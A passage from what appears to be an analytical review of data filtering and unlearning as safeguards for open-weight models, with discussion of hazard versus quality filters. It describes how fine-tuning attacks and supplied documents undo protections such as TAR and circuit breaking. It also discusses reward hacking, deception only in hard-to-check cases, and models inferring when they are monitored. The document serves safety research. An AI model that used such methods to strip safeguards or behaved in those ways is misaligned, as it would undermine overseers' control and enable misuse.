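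Suppose a developer wants an attack to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years, while others prepare defenses against biological weapons. The attack would have to cost $27,000 today if only hardware improves and about $740,000 if algorithms do too. Starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters, the exponent would have to be at least this high:

| Model size (parameters) | Costs fall 1.4 times a year | Costs fall 4.2 times a year |
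|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 |

A low exponent is plausible because larger models learn more from each example, so they might need fewer tokens to recover a subject. With filtering alone, the number of tokens did fall slightly as the models grew, which gives an exponent of about 0.9. With DETER, the number of tokens rose 5.4-fold while model size rose 9.1-fold, which gives an exponent of about 1.8. This result casts doubt on the premise that resistance will scale poorly. If the exponent held for very large models, it would be about high enough for the 700-billion-parameter model in the table.

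But DETER doesn't change the other premises, and a good exponent is not enough when the attack costs only a few cents on a small model, far below $200. If the attack costs about three cents at one billion parameters and the exponent is 1.8, it would cost roughly $50 at 70 billion parameters and $3,000 at 700 billion. These figures are very rough because they extend a trend across a 700-fold increase in size. They also use the PubMed threshold, which is easier to reach than the ability to answer questions about dangerous biology.

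The 4.2-fold annual decline may overstate how quickly attacks on an existing model get cheaper. Better algorithms make it cheaper to train a new model to a given standard, but not necessarily to fine-tune one that is already public. Hardware improvements make both cheaper. But a clever attack can cut the cost much more suddenly than either trend, as warmup did for TAR.

The faster decline applies more clearly to the upper limit on any safeguard's protection. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that nobody will spend a large fraction of the original pretraining cost on an attack, because with that much money an attacker could train their own model without safeguards. At a 4.2-fold annual decline, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $135,000 in three years, and even a perfect safeguard couldn't make the model's capabilities cost more than that to obtain.

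The $10,000 target is somewhat arbitrary too. Someone who can pay for a laboratory might not be put off by another $10,000. And only one person has to pay, because they can publish the altered model for others to download. *Open Technical Problems* notes that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Is good data harder to get than computing power?

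The estimates so far include only computing costs, not the cost of the hazardous text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues spent at least $200,000 on WMDP, about a thousand times the attack's computing cost, which gives some idea of what expert material can cost.

The comparison is inexact because that money bought carefully checked exam questions rather than text for training a model. An attacker may be able to use published papers, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their attack. But papers on topics related to a weapon may not contain the details needed to make one, and someone without expertise would struggle to tell reliable instructions from wrong ones. Restoring a WMDP score could therefore be much easier than restoring the ability to help with a real attack. *Open Technical Problems*, which O'Brien co-wrote, says it is unclear how much of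 an obstacle the data would be.

Getting hazardous data can be an obstacle for an attacker only if the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. A model trained with TAR regained that knowledge after further training on TAR's retain set, so an attacker would need no hazardous text. Filtering the training data forces the attacker to supply the missing knowledge. DETER probably does too, since it includes filtering, but Glarou and Jaggi attacked their models only with medical text. Fine-tuning those models on unrelated text would help show how much medical knowledge they still contain.

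### Attackers with AI agents

The expertise required has been another barrier. To break TAR reliably, Qi and colleagues had to repeat their attacks, examine how the loss changed during training, work out that the first updates were too large and choose a better schedule. Many people who might want to misuse a model could not do this. But the work is ordinary machine-learning engineering, and an AI agent able to do it could try dozens of settings overnight without anyone needing to understand why most of them failed.

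The provider of a closed agent could refuse such requests or watch for them, but these attacks are hard to tell apart from legitimate work. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on PubMed papers exactly as Glarou and Jaggi did. An attacker could also use an open-weight agent, which has no provider to watch it.

Agents would help attackers less with the data. They could quickly find and clean published papers, but they could not easily supply unpublished results or confirm that a laboratory procedure works. Methods that rely on making fine-tuning difficult are therefore likely to lose their value faster than methods that leave the attacker without the necessary knowledge.

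Agents should also change how developers test their safeguards. Safes are rated against attackers with specified tools, and open-weight models could be too. The rating could assume, for example, that the attacker has a capable agent, $1,000 of computing power and all the published papers on the subject. A developer could run that test before release, but would need to repeat it as agents improve, because a model that passed might fail against a newer agent.

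## Which risks does removing knowledge reduce?

A safeguard that withstands a well-resourced attack does little good if the people it stops could easily find the same information elsewhere. Differential progress requires a real gain in safety as well as little spillover into capabilities, and the size of that gain depends on who wants to do harm and what they lack.

### People who lack expertise

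Removing knowledge should help most against people who want to build a weapon and have some technical training but no real expertise. Chen and colleagues had such people in mind when they filtered Anthropic's training data. A professional virologist already knows most of what a filter would remove, and a state weapons program can hire one. A model that explains each step and answers follow-up questions might make up for some of the expertise that a novice lacks and can't hire.

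For a novice, the gain from removal is

safety gain = chance of success with the original model − chance of success with the treated model

Removing knowledge can't reduce risk by more than the original model adds over the internet alone, because the treated model is presumably at least as useful as no model. Suppose a novice would succeed 6% of the time with the original model and 5% with only the internet. Even perfect removal would then prevent at most one success in a hundred attempts. That might still be worth a lot for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

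Unlike a WMDP score, a laboratory trial could provide these percentages. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one that randomly assigned novices to work with language models or with only the internet. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, a way of producing viruses from copies of their genetic material. Adding a third group that used a filtered model would measure the benefit of filtering much more directly than an exam does.

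### When the model can look things up

A filtered model that can't answer a virology question from memory may still be able to answer it after reading the right paper. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers in the WMDP forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test both "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

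The filtered models did well on the open-book test. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal state when it processes hazardous text, made them much worse at using the abstracts. This makes sense because the disruption doesn't depend on whether the hazardous material comes from the model's memory or the prompt. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Fine-tuning probably undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract then provided the information that filtering had kept out of the training data.

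O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument works well for their own experiment, because they asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial. It is less convincing for a real project, which might require someone to find 50 papers, understand them, notice where they conflict and work out why a procedure failed. A novice with a search engine may be able to find the papers but not do the rest.

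An agent with web access could attempt all of them. It would contribute mostly by searching, reading and planning, and filtering out virology removes none of those abilities. The filtered agent might still be worse at the job, because it might not know which terms to search for or which of two conflicting papers to believe. The open-book test can't measure this disadvantage because the researchers gave the model the right abstract each time. A more realistic test would give a filtered agent a browser and a goal, and let it find its own sources.

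The company that runs a closed model can also control what the model looks up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when working for a trusted user. A company can grant or withdraw this access much more easily than it can change what a model knows. But an attacker running an open-weight model chooses which tools it can use, so filtering protects mainly against the use of information that is hard to find or hard to recognize as important.

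### Knowledge and propensities

Developers also want to remove propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. This goal is older than the work on weapons. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training could make models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but that some prompts still led them to produce toxic text. The paper raised the question of whether a model could ever fully "forget" the toxic text in its pretraining data.

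Keeping that text out of the pretraining data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web text for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. Every model then received the same safety training and was fine-tuned on school mathematics, after which the study measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on unfiltered text and 43.8% for one pretrained on only the safest text. Adding rewritten versions of harmful text that put it in context lowered the rate to 33.6%. Examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and explanations of why the harmful material was wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

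Maini and colleagues think the filtered model did worse because it was never trained on unsafe material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. Another possible reason is that keeping only the safest text discards much useful text about sensitive subjects, such as history.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. They then tried to make the models less toxic, either with preference training (DPO) or by steering, which pushes a model's internal state away from toxicity while it writes. The table shows toxicity on one test, scored from 0 to 100.

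| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The toxic text made the model more toxic if it was left untreated, but less toxic after treatment. Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one that had seen toxic text, but weak steering did little damage to either. With more than 10% toxic text, the steered models became more toxic again. The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests for the model that had seen toxic text and 46% for the other. The difference is only 15 requests, which could easily be chance.

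The proposed explanation concerns how a network represents concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state, and a network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the overlap as

entanglement of concept *i* = largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction of some other concept. In a very small network, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. A model that has seen more toxic text may therefore represent toxicity more separately, which would make it easier to suppress without damaging anything else.

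These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering for biology. O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, from propensities, which don't require precise facts. Rathi and Radford's medical experiments fit this idea, since their token-filtered models learned to refuse health questions better than unfiltered ones did.

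The distinction is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues proposed it to reconcile existing results, and they call it speculation. The experiments also differed in what they measured, since the biology tests measured whether a model could answer questions, while most of the toxicity tests measured how it behaved. A more informative comparison would filter both kinds of text from the same data and run the same attacks on the resulting models. Filtering also doesn't always work for knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study that found it ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and concludes that success may depend on the details of the filter.

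### When attackers and defenders need the same knowledge

Even precise factual knowledge may be a poor target for removal if defenders need it as much as attackers do. In biology, a developer can at least try to separate advanced virology from what most doctors and students use. Cybersecurity has no such obvious boundary, because defenders repair the same flaws that intruders exploit.

Barez and colleagues warn that removing knowledge of software vulnerabilities could create blind spots. A model that no longer understands a type of vulnerability may fail to notice it in someone's code, and may introduce it in code it writes. The treated model would then help attackers less but leave more flaws for them to find. Removing the knowledge could even make software less safe overall if attackers used a different model while programmers relied on the treated one.

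Tuning the unlearning loss can't solve this, because the forget set and the retain set contain much the same material. Barez and colleagues recommend controlling who can use the knowledge instead. Much of the protection then depends on verifying that users are security professionals, which isn't possible for an open-weight model.

*Open Technical Problems* lists as an open question whether data filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. It may be able to for some narrow skills, such as running a particular kind of attack from start to finish. But a skill like that depends partly on planning and persistence, which a model learns from many other subjects.

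### Can a model work out what it is missing?

A capable model may be able to reconstruct a missing fact from others it still has. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned how to exploit software but rebuilds the ability from basic programming concepts. A model that has lost one way of making a dangerous chemical might find another, and the new route could be harder for safeguards to detect.

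*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) classifies the ways a model might recover an unlearned fact by reasoning. Suppose a model has unlearned that Mozart was born in Salzburg. It could infer this from the facts that his sister was born in Salzburg and that they were born in the same house. It could retain the birthplace of the composer of *The Magic Flute* and connect it to the name "Mozart" only when someone asks. It could also rule out every other likely city. A test limited to direct questions about where Mozart was born would miss all these routes.

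Better reasoning makes the problem worse. If a fact can be reached in *k* independent ways, and the model succeeds with each one with probability *q*, then

chance of recovering the fact = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

With five independent routes, a model that succeeds at each 10% of the time recovers the fact 41% of the time. At 50%, it recovers the fact 97% of the time. Real routes aren't independent, and some facts, such as the result of an unpublished experiment, may have no route at all. But the calculation suggests why filtering that works on a small model might fail on a much better reasoner trained on the same data.

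Researchers have not settled whether this happens with weapons knowledge in practice. *Open Technical Problems* asks whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter, and notes that researchers have no reliable theory for predicting which abilities a given collection of text will produce.

Some of the closest evidence comes from Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined how much the model could still do with these viruses.

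In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the model on all but one species in a genus of viruses. Within 50 steps, it predicted the missing species' genomes about as well as familiar, harmless sequences. This took 0.72 chip-hours, or about $4 at $6 per chip-hour. Generalizing to a missing genus was much harder. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps improved the model's predictions but left them worse than for the harmless sequences, and in another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Filtering out a broad group of viruses should therefore protect better than filtering out a few species, though it also removes more knowledge that legitimate researchers could use. An attacker who has the missing sequences doesn't need the model to generalize, which is why fine-tuning restored the filtered protein models' abilities so cheaply.

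Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations in viruses that infect humans. At first, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory measurements. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, costing about $170 at the same price, the correlation was 0.164. The researchers got almost the same result, 0.159, without changing the model's weights. They used 5,600 measured examples to train a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts these effects from Evo 2's internal state.

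This suggests that the model had learned something relevant to the missing viruses from the other genomes. However, the same kind of probe reached a correlation of about 0.10 on Llama, a language model that hadn't trained on genomes, so much of the 0.159 may have come from the probe's own training examples. A correlation of 0.164 is weak, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. Wei and colleagues accept that such predictions aren't easy to exploit. Their results cast doubt on filtering as a lasting safeguard for these models, but they don't show that Evo 2 could help someone make a dangerous virus.

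### Filtering against misalignment

A model could cause harm even if nobody misuses it, by pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering training data might reduce this risk too. They propose removing research papers that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage or reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the intended task), as well as documents that encourage such behavior. They hope this would make a model less able and less inclined to misbehave.

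Making a model less capable of misbehaving means removing knowledge, and the biology results give some reason for optimism. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) suggests, for example, that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning might help the model infer when someone is watching. A filter could look for such discussions. But the same material would be useful to a model that helps with safety research, so this is another case in which defenders need the knowledge too.

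Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI in the training data changes a model's propensity to misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of this text. Their filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines. For two other models, they left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then gave each model two sets of questions that described situations and asked it to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. They wrote the synthetic documents to match only the first set.

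| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, unlike in the toxicity experiments, but adding good examples helped much more. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, while the filtered model was trained on almost nothing about such decisions. After the same later training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the unfiltered one, a result similar to the one with toxic text.

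The unfiltered model's 45% rate of choosing the misaligned action is not evidence of a strong tendency to misbehave, since choosing at random would give 50%. The models were also too weak to carry out any of the plans they chose. A small model's answers to two-option questions may be weak evidence of what a capable agent would do during a long task.

Researchers also disagree about whether unlearning can remove a tendency from a model that already has it. Barez and colleagues doubt that removing selected knowledge can reliably correct a model's values, because these emerge from its knowledge and abilities as a whole. Some developers of unlearning methods are more hopeful. They point out that reinforcement learning, which has a model try things and strengthens whatever earns a reward, can strengthen cheating only if the model sometimes cheats. If unlearning eliminated the tendency beforehand,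 the model might never start cheating. They don't want to rely on ordinary refusal training, because later changes to the model can disrupt it.

Skeptics reply that a tendency is a pattern of behavior, not information stored in the weights. On this view, unlearning deception just means training a model to deceive less, and developers can already do that by penalizing deception. Gradient ascent on examples of bad behavior is very similar to giving a negative reward. Both approaches require someone to recognize the bad behavior first. If developers can recognize deception only in easy cases, the model may learn to deceive only in cases that are hard to check.

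Removing a tendency may also be less permanent than removing a fact. A model that has truly lost the date of an event can only guess it, but a capable model that has never cheated can learn to cheat by trial and error if cheating is rewarded. The more hopeful researchers accept that bad tendencies could return during reinforcement learning, but they argue that unlearning research could still make penalties more selective, so that discouraging one behavior does less damage to others. If they are right, capabilities researchers could benefit too, because they also use reinforcement learning and want to correct a model's mistakes without damaging its other skills.

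## Do filters for hazardous text and filters for high-quality text use the same methods?

Developers filter training data mainly because a model learns more from clear explanations than from advertisements and garbled web pages. If similar software can find both dangerous virology and good teaching material, research on hazard filters could help developers build more capable models, even if removing the hazardous text did not itself improve a model.

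### One pipeline, different labels

Both kinds of filter give every document a score and cut at a threshold *t*:

hazard filter: keep a document if its hazard score is below *t*

quality filter: keep a document if its quality score is at least *t*

A developer can turn a hazard filter into a quality filter, or the reverse, by replacing the classifier and reversing the inequality. Suppose six documents have the made-up scores below. The hazard scores run from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5, and the educational scores run from 0 to 5, with a threshold of 3.

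| Document | Hazard score | Educational score | Hazard filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of how influenza adapts to mammals | 0.93 | 4.4 | Discard | Keep |
| Rambling forum post about growing bacteria | 0.62 | 1.1 | Discard | Discard |
| Lecture notes on vaccine design | 0.45 | 4.1 | Keep | Keep |
| News report on a flu outbreak | 0.20 | 2.3 | Keep | Discard |
| Textbook chapter on how cells produce energy | 0.04 | 4.7 | Keep | Keep |
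| Page from a shoe shop | 0.01 | 0.2 | Keep | Discard |

Using both filters leaves the lecture notes and the textbook chapter. If the developer reverses the hazard filter and keeps the quality filter, only the influenza review remains, which is what someone building a specialist virology model would want.

The quality filter alone also keeps the influenza review, because dangerous text can be well written. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found a similar conflict in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, when they scored the same collections of text for quality and toxicity and trained models on different selections. Removing low-quality text improved the models' performance on most tasks but made them produce more toxic text. Removing toxic text did the opposite. The most toxic documents had higher quality scores than the least toxic ones. So the two kinds of filter can use the same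 software and still have opposing effects.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a quality filter of this kind. A large language model scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate the scores. The classifier then processed 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 chip-hours. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 produced FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). A model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the MMLU score of one trained on almost ten times as much text from another dataset.

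O'Brien and colleagues built the second stage of their hazard filter in much the same way. They trained a small classifier on biology documents labeled by experts and ordinary documents labeled by a language model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours. *LittleLearner* (2026) uses the same approach to limit a model to what children learn in primary school. Having a large model label all of FineWeb-Edu would have cost about $46 million, which explains why all three projects trained smaller models.

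FastText, which classifies a document by the words and short phrases in it, takes even less compute. *The Pile* (2021) used it to pick out the better pages from a web crawl. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM dataset, trained it on 200,000 ordinary web pages and 200,000 examples of good text, drawn from instructions for chatbots and popular answers on a forum where people explain things simply. *DataComp-LM* then kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the same kind of classifier, trained on harmful and harmless documents.

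Developers often use both kinds of filter on the same data. O'Brien and colleagues took most of their pretraining text from DCLM, so their hazard filter processed documents that a quality filter had already selected. Rathi and Radford chose the quality-filtered FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests when trained on ordinary FineWeb. To study how to remove medical knowledge, they first needed models that had learned enough of it.

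### Scoring text with two models

Chen and colleagues also tested a more unusual classifier, based on holdout loss. They credit the idea to Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, who wanted to train models faster by skipping examples that teach them little. One could simply train on the examples a model finds hardest, but many of these are hard only because someone labeled them wrongly. Mindermann and colleagues therefore set some data aside, trained a small second model on it, and scored each example by

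reducible holdout loss = loss of the main model − loss of the small model

The made-up numbers below show how this works for photographs that a model has to sort by type of clothing.

| Photograph | Loss of main model | Loss of small model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shirt the main model already recognizes | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| A shirt that someone labeled as a shoe | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| A coat of a kind the main model has not learned yet | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

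The difference is large only for the coat, because the main model has nothing left to learn from the first shirt and no amount of ordinary data would help it predict the wrong label on the second. On a collection of over a million clothing photographs from the web, this method needed 18 times fewer training steps than choosing examples at random and reached a final accuracy 2% higher. The 18-fold figure leaves out the computation needed to score the examples. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three sources of this extra computation, including training the small model and running it on the entire training set.

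To find hazardous text, Chen and colleagues trained a "canary model" on harmful documents and compared it with the base model it came from:

hazard score = loss of the base model − loss of the canary model

A virology paper might have a loss of 3.0 per token under the base model and 2.2 under the canary model. The difference of 0.8 means that the canary model gives each token about 2.2 times as much probability, on average, so the paper probably resembles the harmful documents. An article about basketball would have about the same loss under both models. (The researchers made a second version by putting harmful documents in the prompt instead of training on them.)

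The subtraction is the same, but the hazard score stays fixed, whereas Mindermann and colleagues' score changes as the main model learns. A closer match is *CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tunes a base model on examples of the target tasks and keeps the documents whose loss falls the most. On a set of multiple-choice tests, a model trained on those documents matched one trained on 11 times as much randomly chosen text. Fine-tuning on harmful documents instead, and discarding the documents whose loss falls the most, would give Anthropic's hazard filter.

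However, Anthropic does not seem to have pursued holdout loss far. Chen and colleagues built their version on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data, and they chose a small fine-tuned classifier instead. Researchers who filter for quality seem to have used the idea more, since they have shown that small models can do the scoring. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a pair of models with 150 million parameters to choose data for a model eight times as large.

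### Training on only some of the tokens

Quality researchers have also applied the subtraction to single tokens. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, trained a reference model on carefully chosen text and calculated, for each token,

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

Lin and colleagues then ranked the tokens in each batch by excess loss and trained only on the top 60% for a small model and the top 70% for a larger one. The other tokens stayed in the input as context. Rathi and Radford's loss masking works the same way, except that it uses a classifier for medical text to choose which tokens to leave out of the loss.

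A one-billion-parameter model averaged 21.6% on a group of mathematics tests after further training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. When it was trained only on selected tokens from those pages, it averaged 38.1%. Much of the gain probably came from the reference model used to select the tokens. That model had been trained on half a billion tokens of unusually good mathematics, some of it written by GPT models. When Lin and colleagues instead trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model, the best average was only 24.8%.

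Newer results for fine-tuning are also modest. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compared several ways of selecting tokens when teaching a small Llama model to follow instructions. The overall score was 28.7% with all tokens, 29.8% with the Rho-1 method and 28.3% with tokens chosen at random. Training on selected tokens is well established, but sometimes it barely matters which tokens are selected.

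### Which way do the ideas flow?

In most cases, researchers used a method to improve models before anyone used it to remove hazardous knowledge.

| Method | To improve models | To remove hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying documents by words and phrases | *The Pile*, 2021 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
| Comparing two models' losses | Mindermann and colleagues, 2022 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
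| Training a small classifier on a large model's labels | *The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024 | O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 |
| Training on only some tokens | Lin and colleagues, 2024 | Rathi and Radford, 2026 |

The dates don't prove that safety researchers borrowed each method. Chen and colleagues credit Mindermann and colleagues directly, but Rathi and Radford say they were inspired by research on how individual tokens influence a model. Developers have also removed unwanted text for years. The original version of C4, a 2019 web dataset, left out every page that contained a word from a list of obscene words.

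Some researchers have worked on both capabilities and the removal of hazardous knowledge. Mrinank Sharma and Yarin Gal co-wrote the paper by Mindermann and colleagues. Sharma also co-wrote Anthropic's filtering study, and Gal co-wrote the study by O'Brien and colleagues. Alec Radford was the lead author of the GPT-2 paper before he worked on removing medical knowledge. Researchers like these could just as easily bring ideas from safety work back to capabilities research.

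Influence functions may be the easiest tool to use in either direction. They estimate how a particular document affected a model's behavior:

influence of a document = behavior of the model trained with it − behavior of the model trained without it

Training a new model without each document would take far too much computation, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the difference each document makes. Chen and colleagues suggest using these functions in future hazard filters, as do Rathi and Radford. A good estimate would let a filter catch text that teaches a dangerous ability without looking dangerous, but a developer could also use it to find the documents that most improve a model's programming.

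Researchers have already used influence scores in both directions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) removed either the most or the least influential examples from data that makes models misaligned, then retrained the models. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that its scores worked better than standard influence functions for both removing and inducing an "evil" trait.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent example of capabilities research drawing on ideas from safety research. It argues that developers should use influence estimates to learn what makes text useful, then turn those findings into rules for choosing training data. Its main example comes from safety research. Coalson and colleagues had tried to make a small model less toxic by removing the documents with the most influence on its toxicity. Removing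 half the documents reduced toxicity by only a third and made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Suppressing about 2% of the tokens instead cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

Matlin and colleagues ask whether such a method beats Rathi and Radford's low-compute token classifiers once the compute needed to estimate influence is counted. They thank MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers and also supported Rathi. This is good evidence that hazard-filtering research reaches people who want to improve pretraining, but not that it has improved capabilities so far, because the paper reports no new experiments.

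### What has hazard filtering added?

Rathi and Radford's token classifier is probably the most reusable part of this research. The word "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing, so classifying it requires the words on both sides. Rathi and Radford trained one small language model to read forwards and another to read backwards, then trained a simple classifier on the internal states of both. A pair with 122 million parameters in total got an F1 score of 0.88 on web documents, while ModernBERT, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, got 0.81. A developer could train the same kind of classifier to find clear explanations or correct proofs.

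Rathi and Radford needed training labels for individual tokens, but none existed. They created them using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often describe a feature in words, such as "references to health and medical information". Rathi and Radford found about 600 medical features and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

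Researchers working on data quality had a similar idea earlier. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, used sparse autoencoder features to choose a varied set of training instructions, and the resulting models became more capable. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the features to label and compare whole datasets. Rathi and Radford's contribution was to label single tokens and train a classifier on those labels that needs much less compute.

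Their work on inaccurate labels could be more useful. They gave every token its document's label, which is wrong for many tokens, but the resulting classifier was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. In another experiment, a large token classifier became more accurate than the very small one whose labels it was trained on. The same method did not work for classifiers that judge whole documents.

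Bad labels are a problem in quality filtering. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia raised its FineWeb-Edu score in all 26 subject areas tested. Human annotators also scored pages 0.77 points lower than a language model did, although the researchers had chosen the pages where rewriting made the most difference. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes well-written news articles that a classifier like DCLM's rated almost certainly not high quality, perhaps because its examples of good text were all questions and answers. A token classifier might do better by finding the useful sentences within a page, but if the labels consistently favor one style, a better classifier may just learn that preference more accurately.

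Quality researchers may also learn what to avoid from some results of hazard filtering. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study how errors in training text harm a model, and cite Rathi and Radford's loss masking. They replaced about 10% of the tokens with wrong ones, some random and some plausible. Masking the loss on the plausible errors didn't reduce the damage, because the model still used them as context for later words. Marking the errors in the input undid about 40% of the damage. Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. Compared with the unlearning method RMU, restoring medical knowledge took 3 times as much text when they had only masked the loss, and 13 times as much when they had also hidden the medical words from the model.

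Hazard filters also need different settings from quality filters. A few dangerous documents may be enough to teach a model something harmful, so O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms to miss as few as possible. Researchers filtering for quality can tolerate some poor pages, and they usually discard far more text. The strong filter used by O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8% of documents, whereas the last step of the DCLM filter removed 90%. A classifier tuned for one job would need new thresholds, and probably new training examples, to do the other well.

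### How much difference does this make?

Defenders of hazard filtering can reply that quality research is already so large that a few safety papers hardly matter. The relevant amount of spillover is roughly

spillover = gain in capability × how much sooner capabilities researchers get it

Suppose a token classifier makes pretraining 2% more efficient, but researchers working on data quality would have built one three months later anyway. Publishing the classifier then only gives them the 2% gain three months earlier.

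Researchers who filter for quality seem to be developing similar tools independently of safety research. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, developers fine-tuned a language model to remove advertisements and menus line by line. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026), from the same month as Rathi and Radford's paper, masks unhelpful tokens and builds on work such as Rho-1. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish quality filter modeled on FineWeb-Edu rather than on any safety project. Its developers used a slow, accurate classifier to label 480,000 pieces of text, then trained fastText on the labels. The fastText filter agreed with the slower classifier 94.4% of the time and ran about 90 times as fast.

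These examples support the reply, but they come only from published work. Companies rarely describe their quality filters in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has adapted a hazard classifier to select better text. Adapting one would also be easier for a team inside such a company than for outside readers of the paper, because the team could run both classifiers on the same data with the same software. O'Brien and colleagues released their code, as did Rathi and Radford, which makes reuse easier for outsiders too.

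Improving quality filters may eventually bring little benefit. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of various sizes on a 670-million-token sample of web text and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with no filter if they trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

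If this holds at full scale, quality filtering will become less useful as computing power grows, and so will anything it borrows from hazard filtering. But the change may be a long way off. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter would become the best choice only at about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 40 million times as much computation as O'Brien and colleagues used to train one of their models. The same finding implies that mistakenly discarding harmless documents with a hazard filter could reduce a large model's performance more than it reduces that of the small models researchers have tested.

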